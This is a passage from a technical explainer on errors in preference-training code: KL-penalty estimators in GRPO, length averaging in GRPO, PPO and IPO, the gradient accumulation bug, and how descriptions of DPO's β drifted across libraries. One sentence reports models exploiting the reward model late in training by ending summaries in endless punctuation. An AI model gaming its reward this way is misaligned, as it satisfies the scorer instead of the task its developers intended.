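The mathematics scores with k1 in loss are close to those with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. In the 7B run, the policy ended up further from the reference with k1 in loss than with no penalty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that k1 adds. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did and made training steadier.

But k2 also gave slightly lower scores than k3, and both gave far lower scores than training with no penalty. A β of 0.5 is 500 times the coefficient in DeepSeek-R1, so it probably kept both models from learning much. The experiment supports the analysis of the gradients, but it gives no reason to expect that correcting them would improve benchmark scores.

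*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025, revised March 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It tests k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems at values of β from 0.05 to 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, which fits the negative gradients in the two-answer example. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable at some values of β, and the Qwen model collapsed at every β when it was updated four times per batch.

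k3 in loss was stable in both models despite its wrong gradient. This is important counter-evidence, because GRPO made k3 in loss popular and many people have trained models with it. *A Comedy of Estimators* suggests that training was stable because k3 in loss still minimises a real divergence at each token.

Models trained with k1 in reward nevertheless scored higher. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement over k3 in loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. In a further test on Qwen, the researchers put the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. k3 in both places also beat k3 in loss alone, so the gradient seems to matter more than the choice of formula.

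These comparisons hold β fixed, but the same β can constrain a model more tightly under one penalty than under another. Raising β lowered scores throughout the study, so part of the advantage of k1 in reward could come from a weaker effective constraint. Comparing the models at equal drift would test this. *A Comedy of Estimators* measured the models' drift in the swapped direction and the variety of their output, but concluded that neither directly explained the difference in scores. It also found less variety with the correct gradient than with k3 in loss, whereas Liu and colleagues found slightly more.

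Results from diffusion language models are mixed too. In preliminary experiments for *MDPO*, k2 and k3 performed about equally well. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that on Sudoku puzzles, training was unstable with k1 or k3, while k2 reached the highest reward. That method computes the penalty from an estimate of the whole response's log-probability. k3 contains the exponential of the difference between two such estimates, and this exponential can become very large for a long response. Applying k3 one token at a time keeps the differences smaller, which may be why k3 is more stable in ordinary language models.

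### What the libraries have changed

Tang and Munos named TRL and Open Instruct as libraries that differentiate KL estimates, and traced the same practice to the pseudocode in the GRPO papers. *A Comedy of Estimators* says that incorrect gradients spread to widely used libraries, citing TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, among others. How the formula spread between these libraries is a separate question from what each library now offers.

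OpenRLHF has made the clearest correction. Liu and colleagues report that its maintainers merged the paper's "k2 in loss" formulation. They also report that ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, uses this formulation and periodically replaces the reference model with a newer copy of the policy.

*A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings that select k1 in reward in three libraries:

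| Library | Settings for k1 in reward |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

The correct penalty is therefore available, but users have to know to ask for it, and the names don't help them. In verl, k3 is also called `low_var_kl`, which refers to the low variance that makes it a good estimate, not to its gradient.

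verl also gained an option called `k3+`, which reports the value of k3 but trains with the gradient of k2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists this combination as having a correct value, a correct gradient and no negative estimates. In verl, however, the option had never worked. MaxwellJryao (2026), a contributor who submitted the repair on GitHub, found that choosing it crashed the run at the first step involving the KL term. The maintainers merged the fix on 20 April 2026. The crash at least alerted users to the problem, whereas k3 in loss runs without complaint. The description of the fix cites Schulman's note for the combination of value and gradient, although the note doesn't mention gradients.

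Other repairs keep the penalty in the loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues multiply the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. Differentiating through that ratio supplies the missing term, so even k3 gives the intended gradient for each token. At each position, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sums the divergence exactly over the most likely tokens and samples only one of the others to estimate the rest. The paper proves that the estimate's value and gradient are both correct on average at each position.

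Recent papers on distillation, where Tang and Munos found the largest effect, tend to be explicit about the choice of estimator. *KDRL* (2025), from the same month as Tang and Munos's paper, states that k3 has a biased gradient and k2 an unbiased one. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) specifies that its reward is the negative of k1, not of k2 or k3, and calls the distinction important.

Many developers have removed the penalty instead, so the choice of formula no longer affects their training. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0 in its recipe for GSPO, as that method's developers did. Prime-RL, another library, appears to have deleted its KL loss entirely. A very small coefficient, such as the 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1, also limits the harm the wrong gradient can do, at least while the policy stays close to the reference.

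The penalty may still help when a model trains on old samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* also tested running generation and training in parallel, so the policy learned from responses sampled from much earlier versions of itself. Training was unstable without a penalty. At β = 0.005, both k1 in reward and k3 in loss stabilised it, and k1 in reward again produced the better model. None of the four configurations has an exactly correct gradient in that setting, so the derivations for fresh samples can't explain the result.

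## What goes wrong when code sums or averages over tokens differently?

Code that averages over tokens where a formula sums them, or averages over the wrong set of tokens, gives some tokens too much influence on training. This can make a model's wrong answers longer, or make a value of β that should constrain the model tightly constrain it very loosely. Tutorials often don't mention the choice because their formulas treat a whole response as one item, $y$, with one probability.

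Some of these differences are bugs, and others are design choices that few people documented. Hugging Face corrected an error in October 2024 in how libraries combined small batches. This was clearly a bug, because the same data gave different results depending on how a user split it to fit in memory. The PPO code in at least five projects divided by response length, although the published formula does not. GRPO's published formula does include that division, so code that also includes it correctly implements a questionable design. IPO's inventors never discussed whether to sum or average.

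### IPO's target, per response or per token

IPO trains the policy towards a log-ratio margin of 1/(2β) on each pair, which is 5 when β is 0.1. If the code sums log-probabilities over each response, reaching that target means raising the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one about 150-fold. If the code averages them, still under the name IPO and with the same β, the target is a margin of 5 per token. For two 200-token responses, that is a total margin of 1,000, which means raising the odds by a factor with more than 400 digits.

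Hugging Face added IPO to TRL in version 0.7.5 (*IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*). The loss summed log-probabilities over tokens, and Hugging Face later changed this to an average. The notes for version 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, report that the corrected loss gave consistent results in new experiments.

Those experiments mattered because Hugging Face had published a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which can learn from responses labelled individually as good or bad). Its code, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, trains two models, Zephyr and OpenHermes, with each loss at the same ten values of β from 0.01 to 0.9, for a total of 60 runs.

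With a sum, those values give IPO targets from 50 down to 0.6 for a whole response. A margin of 0.6 spread over 200 tokens is 0.003 per token, which would barely change the model. With an average, the smallest target is 0.6 per token, or about 110 for the response. A poor score for IPO in the summed version could therefore have come from a far tighter constraint rather than a weakness of the method.

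Hugging Face reran the comparison using the average. Argilla, which makes tools for preparing training data, described mixed results for IPO in *RLHF and alternatives* (March 2024). On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, IPO did well with Zephyr but not with OpenHermes. Argilla judged that IPO needed more experiments and told readers to install the development version of TRL because of a "discrepancy" in the released version.

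The word "fixed" overstates the case for calling the sum a bug. IPO's inventors had tested it only on bandit problems, where each choice is a single action with no tokens to add up. Applied literally to a language model, their formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) gives TRL's averaging as an example of code that differs from the published method. Its co-authors include Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, the lead author of the IPO paper. It calls the summed version "IPO" and the averaged one "IPO (avg)", and treats both as legitimate.

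### What an average does to the objective

Grinsztajn and colleagues also worked out which objective the average corresponds to. They replace the product of a response's token probabilities with its geometric mean, solve the RLHF problem relative to a reference model treated in the same way, and convert the solution back. Rearranged, their result for a response of $|y|$ tokens is:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = |y|\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)\right)$$

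The ordinary solution has no factor of $|y|$. If the term in brackets is 0.05, a 20-token response becomes 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and a 200-token response about 22,000 times as likely. Averaging therefore loosens the constraint on long responses, and training no longer targets the optimum of the usual RLHF objective.

This can still be a reasonable thing to do. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained Llama2-7B to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and IPO, summing in some runs and averaging in others, and scored the summaries with a reward model. These were the best values of β:

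| Method | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 |
| IPO | 0.01 | 0.3 |

In both cases, the best β was thirty times higher with averaging than with summing, although the paper's main text says ten times. For IPO, the two best settings correspond to similar amounts of change. The target is 50 per summary with summing and 1.7 per token with averaging, or roughly 70 to 100 for summaries of 40 to 60 tokens. Someone who switched versions without changing β would be far from the best setting.

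The averaged versions learned more slowly, then reached higher rewards before falling back to about the same level as the others. They were also more prone to exploiting the reward model late in training, when some summaries ended in endless punctuation. Training made two passes through the data, and for the first one and a half, averaging gave higher rewards for summaries of the same length. The evidence is from one task, and the reward model used for scoring matched only about 72% of the human preferences in the validation data.

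### Response length in GRPO and PPO

In reinforcement learning, dividing by length can teach a model to write longer wrong answers. Without its clipping rule and KL penalty, GRPO's objective for a group of $G$ responses is:

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the response's advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The factor $1/|y_i|$ causes the problem. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalized 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000.

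The correct gradient applies the full advantage to every token, because lowering the probability of any one token lowers the probability of the whole response. The longer answer's extra tokens therefore don't make up for the division by length. After the division, the update is the same as if each response's reward were its advantage divided by its length. The 1,000-token wrong answer is then treated as ten times less bad than the short one. But among right answers, training favours the shorter ones.

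Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). (A different Liu and colleagues studied KL estimators.) DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer and longer responses as training went on, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspected that part of the growth came from the formula.

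"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" also examines PPO, whose published objective sums over tokens without dividing by length. The PPO code in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero all divided by length. This is a clearer error than GRPO's because the code contradicts the formula, and it existed before the GRPO paper. Two of the five projects had reproduced the growth in response length with PPO. This seemed to show that the growth did not depend on GRPO, but their code contained the same bias.

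Liu and colleagues think programmers may have carried this averaging over from pre-training, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length. Averaging over a block then divides every token's loss by the same constant. Responses vary in length, so the same line of code gives each token in a longer response less weight.

Their remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant such as the maximum response length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. They compared it with ordinary GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. While the reward was rising, responses grew longer under both methods. After it levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's,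 and its accuracy was about the same.

The main benefit was therefore fewer wasted tokens, not better reasoning. Liu and colleagues also report 43.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with a 7-billion-parameter model, then a record for that size. That result doesn't isolate the correction's effect, because the recipe also used a particular base model, prompt format and set of questions.

### Is length really the cause?

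Dr. GRPO removes two divisions, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't show which of them lengthened the responses. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) suggests that dividing by the standard deviation did. In its experiments on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, responses grew faster and stayed longer with that division. The researchers then trained one model on only the positive advantages and another on only the negative ones. The first behaved like a model trained without the division, and the second like one trained with it. They concluded that the negative advantages alone caused the early growth.

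The arithmetic makes this plausible. If one answer in 16 is right, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.24, so dividing by it makes every advantage about four times larger, including those that push the model away from its wrong answers. If half the answers are right, dividing only doubles the advantages. The division therefore pushes a model that fails most puzzles at first much harder away from what it usually writes.

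*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both their right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on their right ones. The paper attributes this to the division by length, but negative advantages could have caused it instead.

Dividing by length doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only right answers with training on only wrong answers, which the bias could easily distort. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the corrected loss, the performance trends stayed the same.

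Practitioners now learn about both divisions from guides as well as papers. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO to anyone whose responses are getting longer while accuracy isn't changing. It explains the effect on length correctly, but wrongly says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than prompts the model answers correctly half the time. When one answer in 16 is right, the average size of GRPO's advantages is 0.48, compared with 1 when half are right. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the averages would be 0.12 and 0.5. The division therefore raises the weight of very easy and very hard prompts, but not above that of prompts the model gets right half the time.

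### The disagreement over the remedy

Some who accept the diagnosis use a fix other than Dr. GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover later work, lists seven other methods that drop the division by length. The main alternative is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that sums the losses of all tokens in a group and divides by the total number of tokens. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, uses this formula so that long responses don't receive too small a penalty.

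The next table compares the three on two groups of responses. In group 1, the right answer has 100 tokens and the wrong one has 900. In group 2, both answers have 100 tokens. Each figure is the weight on each token of the wrong answer, before it is multiplied by the advantage.

| Method | Loss divided by | Wrong answer in group 1 | Wrong answer in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each response's length | 0.00056 | 0.005 |
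| DAPO | Total tokens in the group | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant, here 3,000 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |

DAPO gives every token in a group the same weight, so a wrong answer's penalty per token doesn't shrink when it is longer than the others in its group. But a token in group 1 still counts for a fifth as much as one in group 2, because group 1 has five times as many tokens in total. Only dividing by a constant removes length from the weights entirely. The resulting weights are smaller overall, but Adam largely cancels a factor that scales every gradient equally.

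GRPO's original division also has an advantage, which is that every response contributes equally. Under Dr. GRPO, a 3,000-token response supplies thirty times as many terms to the gradient as a 100-token one, so a few long responses could dominate an update. A developer can reasonably choose GRPO's version for that reason, provided they know it also favours long wrong answers and don't mistake the extra length for better reasoning.

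### The gradient accumulation error

A large batch needs a lot of memory, so developers often split it into micro-batches, compute a gradient for each, and add these up before updating the model. This technique, gradient accumulation, should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once. For $K$ micro-batches, where micro-batch $j$ has $m_j$ tokens and a summed loss of $L_j$, many libraries instead computed the quantity on the right:

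$$\frac{\sum_j L_j}{\sum_j m_j} \quad\text{(correct)} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \frac{L_j}{m_j} \quad\text{(average of averages)}$$

Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The mean over all 100 tokens is 1.10, but averaging the two means gives 1.50 because each token in the short micro-batch then has nine times as much weight as each token in the long one.

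Daniel and Michael Han, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, brought the problem to wide attention in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). They credit the discovery to a researcher who reported it in 2021 and to Benjamin Marie, who found it again a week before their post. They trained a model on batches of 16 examples, and the more pieces they split each batch into, the higher the loss was. The loss curves matched when they removed the division by token count, so the fault lay in the denominator and not in rounding errors, which some people had blamed.

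The error could persist for three years because a wrong denominator doesn't crash a training run, and the run still looks normal. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, Lambert teaches that the hardest bugs are silent coding mistakes rather than errors in the mathematics.

Its effect on the finished model is less certain. The Hans compared weights trained with split batches to weights trained with an unsplit batch, and the distance between them grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces rose. Rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. They say their fix cuts the error by more than a factor of ten, which is hard to reconcile with the rounding error, since going from 0.0286 to 0.0068 is only about a factor of four. They didn't test whether the models became better or worse at anything.

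The post also includes a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss whatever its length, which is unrealistic. If the 10-token micro-batch had a mean loss of 1 and the 90-token one a mean loss of 2, the correct loss would be 1.90, and the faulty method would still give 1.50, which is too low. The loss probably came out higher in practice because short texts give the model less context, so their tokens tend to be harder to predict.

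In a Hacker News discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training*, the commenter xcodevn argued that the old behaviour was "a feature, not a bug", since it gave every example equal weight rather than every token. Another commenter replied that the correction is what maximises the probability of the data. Weighting examples equally is a reasonable choice, but the old code did so only when each micro-batch held a single example. When a micro-batch held several, each example's weight depended on which others were in the same micro-batch. A user who increased the micro-batch size, perhaps after buying a graphics card with more memory, would have unknowingly changed the objective.

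Ordinary DPO avoids this error because its loss is one number per pair, so averaging over micro-batches with equal numbers of pairs gives the correct result. The error affects supervised fine-tuning, which often comes before DPO, and can also occur in reinforcement learning when the code divides by a token count. *Gazal-R1* acknowledges that its code counts tokens only within the local batch, so results vary slightly with the local batch size even when the effective batch size is constant.

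### Corrections and option names

Hugging Face fixed its trainers within days of the Unsloth post, but anyone who had written a custom loss now had to handle a new value, `num_items_in_batch`. In *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation*, a user named jiosephlee took it to be the batch size times the number of accumulation steps, which would be a count of examples, and asked whether to divide by it. In November, laurb (2024) complained on Hugging Face's forum of finding no explanation of how to use it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now defines it as the number of prediction targets, in effect tokens, across all the micro-batches. If a custom loss doesn't accept it, the trainer still divides by the number of accumulation steps.

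The opposite mistake has also occurred. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of Transformers 4.46.1 reported a much larger loss with gradient accumulation than without it. Unsloth later had to patch Hugging Face's `Trainer` class to prevent the loss from being scaled twice for some models, including Gemma 3, in Transformers 4.57.

Most current option names don't reveal what the code divides by:

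| Library and setting | What the loss divides by |
|---|---|
| TRL, DPO: `sigmoid` (the default) | Nothing; it sums over each response |
| TRL, DPO: `sigmoid_norm` | Each response's length |
| TRL, DPO: `ipo` | Each response's length |
| TRL, GRPO: `grpo` | Each response's length |
| TRL, GRPO: `dr_grpo` | A constant |
| Transformers: `num_items_in_batch` | All tokens in the accumulated batch |

On its page for the DPO trainer, Hugging Face describes `ipo` without mentioning that it averages log-probabilities over tokens. A reader has to find the page for a different trainer, TPO, where Hugging Face states that the IPO loss uses "length-normalized log-probabilities". Axolotl, another fine-tuning tool, used to offer IPO as a separate method but now treats it as a type of DPO loss, which makes it even easier to assume that β has the same scale in IPO and DPO.

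The `sigmoid_norm` option has a clearer name, but its attribution is confusing. Hugging Face's documentation credits it to the SimPO paper, which describes a different loss that drops the reference model `sigmoid_norm` keeps. When BrownianNotion submitted the code to add the option, an automated review named the Tülu 3 paper as the primary source instead.

Hugging Face provides a configuration meant to reproduce the Dr. GRPO paper's setting. It selects `dr_grpo`, eight responses per prompt and a limit of 3,000 tokens, but has no separate setting for the division by the standard deviation. Anyone who copies it should check whether that division is still on, because the Countdown experiments suggest that the division alone can lengthen responses.

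## How do these errors travel from one source to the next?

These errors spread mostly by copying, but the two cases with the best evidence went wrong at different points. Descriptions of β began correctly, lost detail as programmers copied and shortened them, and became wrong when some writers added their own claims about which way β works. The GRPO paper used the k3 formula for the KL penalty in a way that gives the wrong gradient, and the error spread when the formula was copied accurately into training libraries.

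Copying is easy to show when one text names another or repeats an odd detail from it. No such evidence shows where the inverted account of β first appeared.

### How the description of β lost its direction

The DPO paper includes a short Python function whose comment describes β as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty". A careful reader can infer that a higher β strengthens the penalty and so keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

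Rafailov and colleagues also released a longer version of the function, with a vaguer comment. On 14 July 2023, the GitHub user Tony363 (2023) posted what is almost certainly a copy of it. The comment calls β a temperature parameter, "typically something in the range of 0.1 to 0.5", and adds, "We ignore the reference model as beta -> 0." Tony363 doesn't name a source, but the function's two settings, `beta` and `reference_free`, are the only loss options that Rafailov and colleagues list for their code, and they also recommend 0.1 to 0.5 as a starting point.

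This comment doesn't mention the KL penalty, so readers have to infer the effect of raising β from its last sentence. If training ignores the reference model when β is near zero, a higher β should give the reference model more weight.

Hugging Face repeated both sentences almost word for word in early documentation for TRL, and they were still there in version 0.9.4, from June 2024. Programmers elsewhere then adapted TRL's code. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, named TRL's trainer file as its starting point and kept the whole comment on β. It even kept the underscores around `_provided_` in the comment on `reference_free`. PyTorch's programmers linked to an exact version and line of the TRL file in torchtune's *DPOLoss*, but they left out the sentence about β tending to zero.

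The link to Anyscale's *Preference Tuning With DPO* is less certain. Anyscale refers readers to the DPO paper, doesn't mention TRL, and gives a range of 0 to 1 for beta. But its remark that the reference model "is ignored as beta tends to zero" closely resembles the 2023 comment.

| Source | "Temperature" | 0.1 to 0.5 | Reference ignored as β → 0 | Stated effect of a higher β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
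| Tony363 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| TRL documentation, version 0.9.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Cerebras | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| PyTorch | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Anyscale | No | No | Yes | Closer to the reference |
| EasyDeL | Yes | No | No | More focus on "preference matching" |
| Smol course | Yes | Yes | No | Further from the reference |

None of the sources that kept the sentence about β tending to zero states the effect backwards. The smol course, which inverts it, and EasyDeL, which strongly suggests the inversion, both lack that sentence. Seven sources found by hand can't establish a cause, and torchtune shows that dropping the sentence doesn't always lead to a mistake. Still, the sentence was the only part of the comment that conflicted with the wrong guess.

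The smol course also recommends the range for β, where the earlier wording was only "typically". In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, so "0.1 to 0.5" may just span those two settings. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists settings from published papers, has at least eight preference-training recipes with β below 0.1. Three of these use DPO's own loss with some addition.

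### How a vague phrase acquired the wrong direction

EasyDeL's developer almost certainly worked from TRL. EasyDeL's twelve loss types have the same names and order as the first twelve in Hugging Face's 2025 documentation. Hugging Face now describes β as "controlling the deviation from the reference model", and EasyDeL's description differs only by two missing articles. TRL's next sentence correctly states the direction of β's effect, but EasyDeL has the sentence about preference matching in its place. The same text appears in EasyDeL's release 0.1.0. If TRL's sentence already existed when the developer wrote EasyDeL's description, someone replaced a correct statement with a misleading one, perhaps while trying to make it friendlier.

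The smol course has the same publisher as TRL and uses TRL in its examples, so its writers had easy access to the older wording. Where they introduce the loss, they call β "a temperature parameter controlling optimization strength". The direction of β's effect in their table of settings doesn't come from any earlier source in this chain. They may have inferred it from the formula above the table, where β multiplies the preference margin, or taken it from somewhere else.

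The word "strength" is hard to trace. In the DPO paper's function, it refers to the strength of the KL penalty. In ServiceNow's *LanguageModelDPOLossConfig*, β "controls strength of preference optimization", which matches the smol course except for a missing "the". Neither cites the other, and the phrase is short enough that two people could have written it independently. Twinkle's *DPO Loss* has "Temperature parameter controlling preference strength", which also doesn't specify what raising β does. The developers of Artifex, a library for generative models, wrote "Higher values = stronger preference." Thinking Machines used almost the same phrase as Twinkle and added that a higher value is more conservative.

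Copying a phrase exactly can also preserve its vagueness. *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute*, a forum post, repeats the DPO paper's phrase "controlling the deviation from the base reference policy". The phrase is accurate, but a reader has to guess whether "controlling" means restraining the deviation or increasing it.

Artifex's documentation also calls `reference_free=True` "SimPO mode", although the option was already in the July 2023 code, before SimPO existed. The option removes the reference model from the DPO loss, but Artifex's DPO configuration has no setting for γ, SimPO's target reward margin. Someone who used this option to test SimPO would be testing a different loss.

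### How k3 reached the libraries

In a 2020 note, Schulman presented k3 as a way to measure the KL divergence. DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, put k3 into the training objective. It cited the note and described the estimator as unbiased and always positive.

DeepSeekMath's appendix also derives the gradient of the new objective. Leaving aside clipping and the averaging over tokens, the update multiplies each token's ∇log π by

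$$A_i + \beta(\delta - 1)$$

where δ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This is exactly what software computes when it differentiates k3 in the loss. A programmer who checked a library against the paper would therefore find that they agreed. The discrepancy appears only on comparing either of them with the true gradient of the KL divergence, as Tang and Munos did more than a year later.

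Tang and Munos blame the pseudocode in the GRPO papers, but in verl and OpenRLHF, comments beside the code for KL estimates link to Schulman's note. These links show where the formula originated, but the programmers could have copied it from DeepSeekMath, from the note or from each other. The formula has only three terms and no accidental detail, like the stray underscores in Cerebras's code, that would reveal which source they used.

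Pan's study of seven libraries showed that most of the people adapting these methods didn't invent them. They are therefore likely to rely on the printed formula, though they can also notice mistakes that the inventors missed.

### Why the errors last

A misunderstanding of β doesn't stop a training run, and the loss still falls. The reward margin also rises when the model drifts too far from the reference, but in 2025 Hugging Face told TRL users that a rising margin "indicates that the model is improving and generating better responses over time". A user who mistakenly lowered β to keep the model closer to the reference would see the margin rise and could conclude that the change had worked.

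TRL, torchtune, EasyDeL, Cerebras and Artifex all set β to 0.1 by default. Many users keep that value, so the mistake doesn't affect them, but they also have no reason to check whether the description of β is right.

The default can also change without warning when a user switches libraries. ServiceNow sets β to 1, which constrains the model much more tightly than 0.1. Many readers would expect a higher β to loosen the constraint if they saw it described as the "strength of preference optimization".

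Old text stays online after its source changes. BOINC AI's copy of the TRL documentation still had the old sentences about β in December 2025, and an old release page from Cerebras still had them in July 2026. These sentences are vague rather than wrong, but a sentence that states a relationship backwards could stay online in the same way.

Links back to the source don't necessarily help. Cerebras links to the latest version of TRL's file, which may no longer match the code Cerebras adapted. PyTorch links to one specific version, which does match but will never include later corrections.

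A thorough revision can still leave a sentence that needs work unchanged. Between two releases of torchtune, PyTorch moved the DPO loss to another module, removed the choice of loss types and added two paragraphs explaining the method, but kept the description of β word for word.

Revisions can also remove correct information. In 2025, Hugging Face explained that a smaller β gives IPO a larger target margin, and that IPO averages log-probabilities over tokens while DPO sums them. It wrongly attributed the averaging to the IPO paper but correctly described what the code computed. By August 2026, Hugging Face had cut both explanations from the IPO entry and shortened its descriptions of several other losses.

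Readers catch mistakes, but not reliably. One reader objected to the inverted sentence in Wolfe's article, but several others praised the article's clarity or derivations without mentioning the problem. They may have missed it, or noticed it and assumed that Wolfe knew better.

### What studies of copied code show

Researchers have measured copying on a much larger scale in other kinds of software. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. It found such code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those contained at least one insecure snippet.

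Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2019) studied copying in the other direction, from open-source projects into Stack Overflow answers. In *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, they compared 72,365 Java snippets from the site with the code of 111 projects and found strong evidence that people had copied 153 of the snippets from the projects. In 100 of these cases the project had since changed its code, and 10 of the outdated snippets contained bugs. TRL's β docstring has a similar history, since copies of it kept the old text after the original changed.

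Pointing out a problem often doesn't get it fixed. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019) found that only 20.5% of answers were ever updated after someone noticed they were obsolete.

These percentages don't transfer directly to preference training. Most practitioners import TRL or verl instead of pasting a loss function into their own code. A library's maintainers can fix an error for everyone who installs the next release, while pasted code doesn't update when its source is corrected. Once someone finds an error in a popular training library, it may therefore disappear faster than the Stack Overflow studies suggest.

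Wrong explanations could last longer than outdated code. When a library removes an old function, programs that call it stop working, and programmers have to find the replacement. People who misunderstand β get no comparable warning. The Stack Overflow studies measured copied code, but a person can copy a wrong explanation while running a correct program.

### Language models as readers and writers of documentation

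Programmers increasingly get code from language models, which learn from both old and new material. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, tested seven models on 28,125 code-completion prompts involving 145 outdated functions with known replacements, from eight Python libraries. All seven models sometimes suggested the outdated function, much more often when the surrounding code was also old. The researchers attributed this partly to outdated calls in the training data.

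Something similar could happen with β, since the web contains correct, vague and inverted descriptions of it. But the comparison is imperfect because, unlike a library's renaming of a function, the right direction for β is something a model can infer from the RLHF objective. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often language models give the inverted description.

Giving a model documentation helps, but makes it depend on what the documentation contains. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues gave models the documentation for four less common Python libraries, covering 1,017 functions, and performance improved by 83% to 220%. Code examples helped more than descriptions or lists of parameters, and the models could sometimes work around small errors in the text.

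If the same holds for training libraries, a bad example may do more damage than a bad sentence. Hugging Face encourages this kind of reading. Its *Paper Index* explains how to open papers from the command line, which it calls "particularly handy for coding agents", and gives a block of settings for each method. At least two of these blocks could mislead an agent or a person:

- The settings under DeepSeekMath come from DeepSeek-R1, and a comment explains that the DeepSeekMath paper "doesn't specify its hyperparameters". In fact the paper gives several, including a KL coefficient of 0.04 and 64 responses per question. The *Paper Index* has 0.001 and 16.
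- The settings for IPO include a learning rate of 0.01, which the IPO paper used for bandit problems, not language models. TRL's default learning rate for DPO is 0.000001, so the recipe's rate is 10,000 times higher and would almost certainly ruin a language model.

The IPO recipe accurately reproduces a published number. An agent that checked the number against the paper would find a match, as would a programmer who checked k3 against DeepSeekMath. To notice the problem, the agent would need to know what the paper's experiment trained.

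Language models also help write explanations. Matthew Willetts credits Codex and Claude with helping on a DPO tutorial from June 2026. Its opening contains the familiar claim that DPO has "No reward model", followed by the more accurate remark that it produces no *separate* one. The tutorial doesn't indicate whether Willetts or a model wrote either phrase. Documentation services now treat models as readers too. The service that hosts *DPO loss*, a page about a small training project, uses the slogan "Build docs developers (and LLMs) love".

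A model that writes documentation from existing documentation could reword an inverted claim without the shared phrases that make human copying traceable. It is unknown whether this has already happened with β. The inverted accounts in the smol course, EasyDeL and Artifex could all be human guesses about a vague phrase.

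## What have these errors done to experiments and replications?

Bugs and undocumented choices in training code have changed the results of controlled experiments. In one recent case, bugs made five published methods look better than a standard approach that in fact beat them. Other comparisons went wrong because researchers badly tuned or measured the baseline, the existing method or model they judged a new one against. The evidence that wrong explanations have affected experiments is much weaker. No public bug report, forum thread or paper seems to document a training run that failed because someone believed the inverted account of β.

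### Evidence from simulated robots

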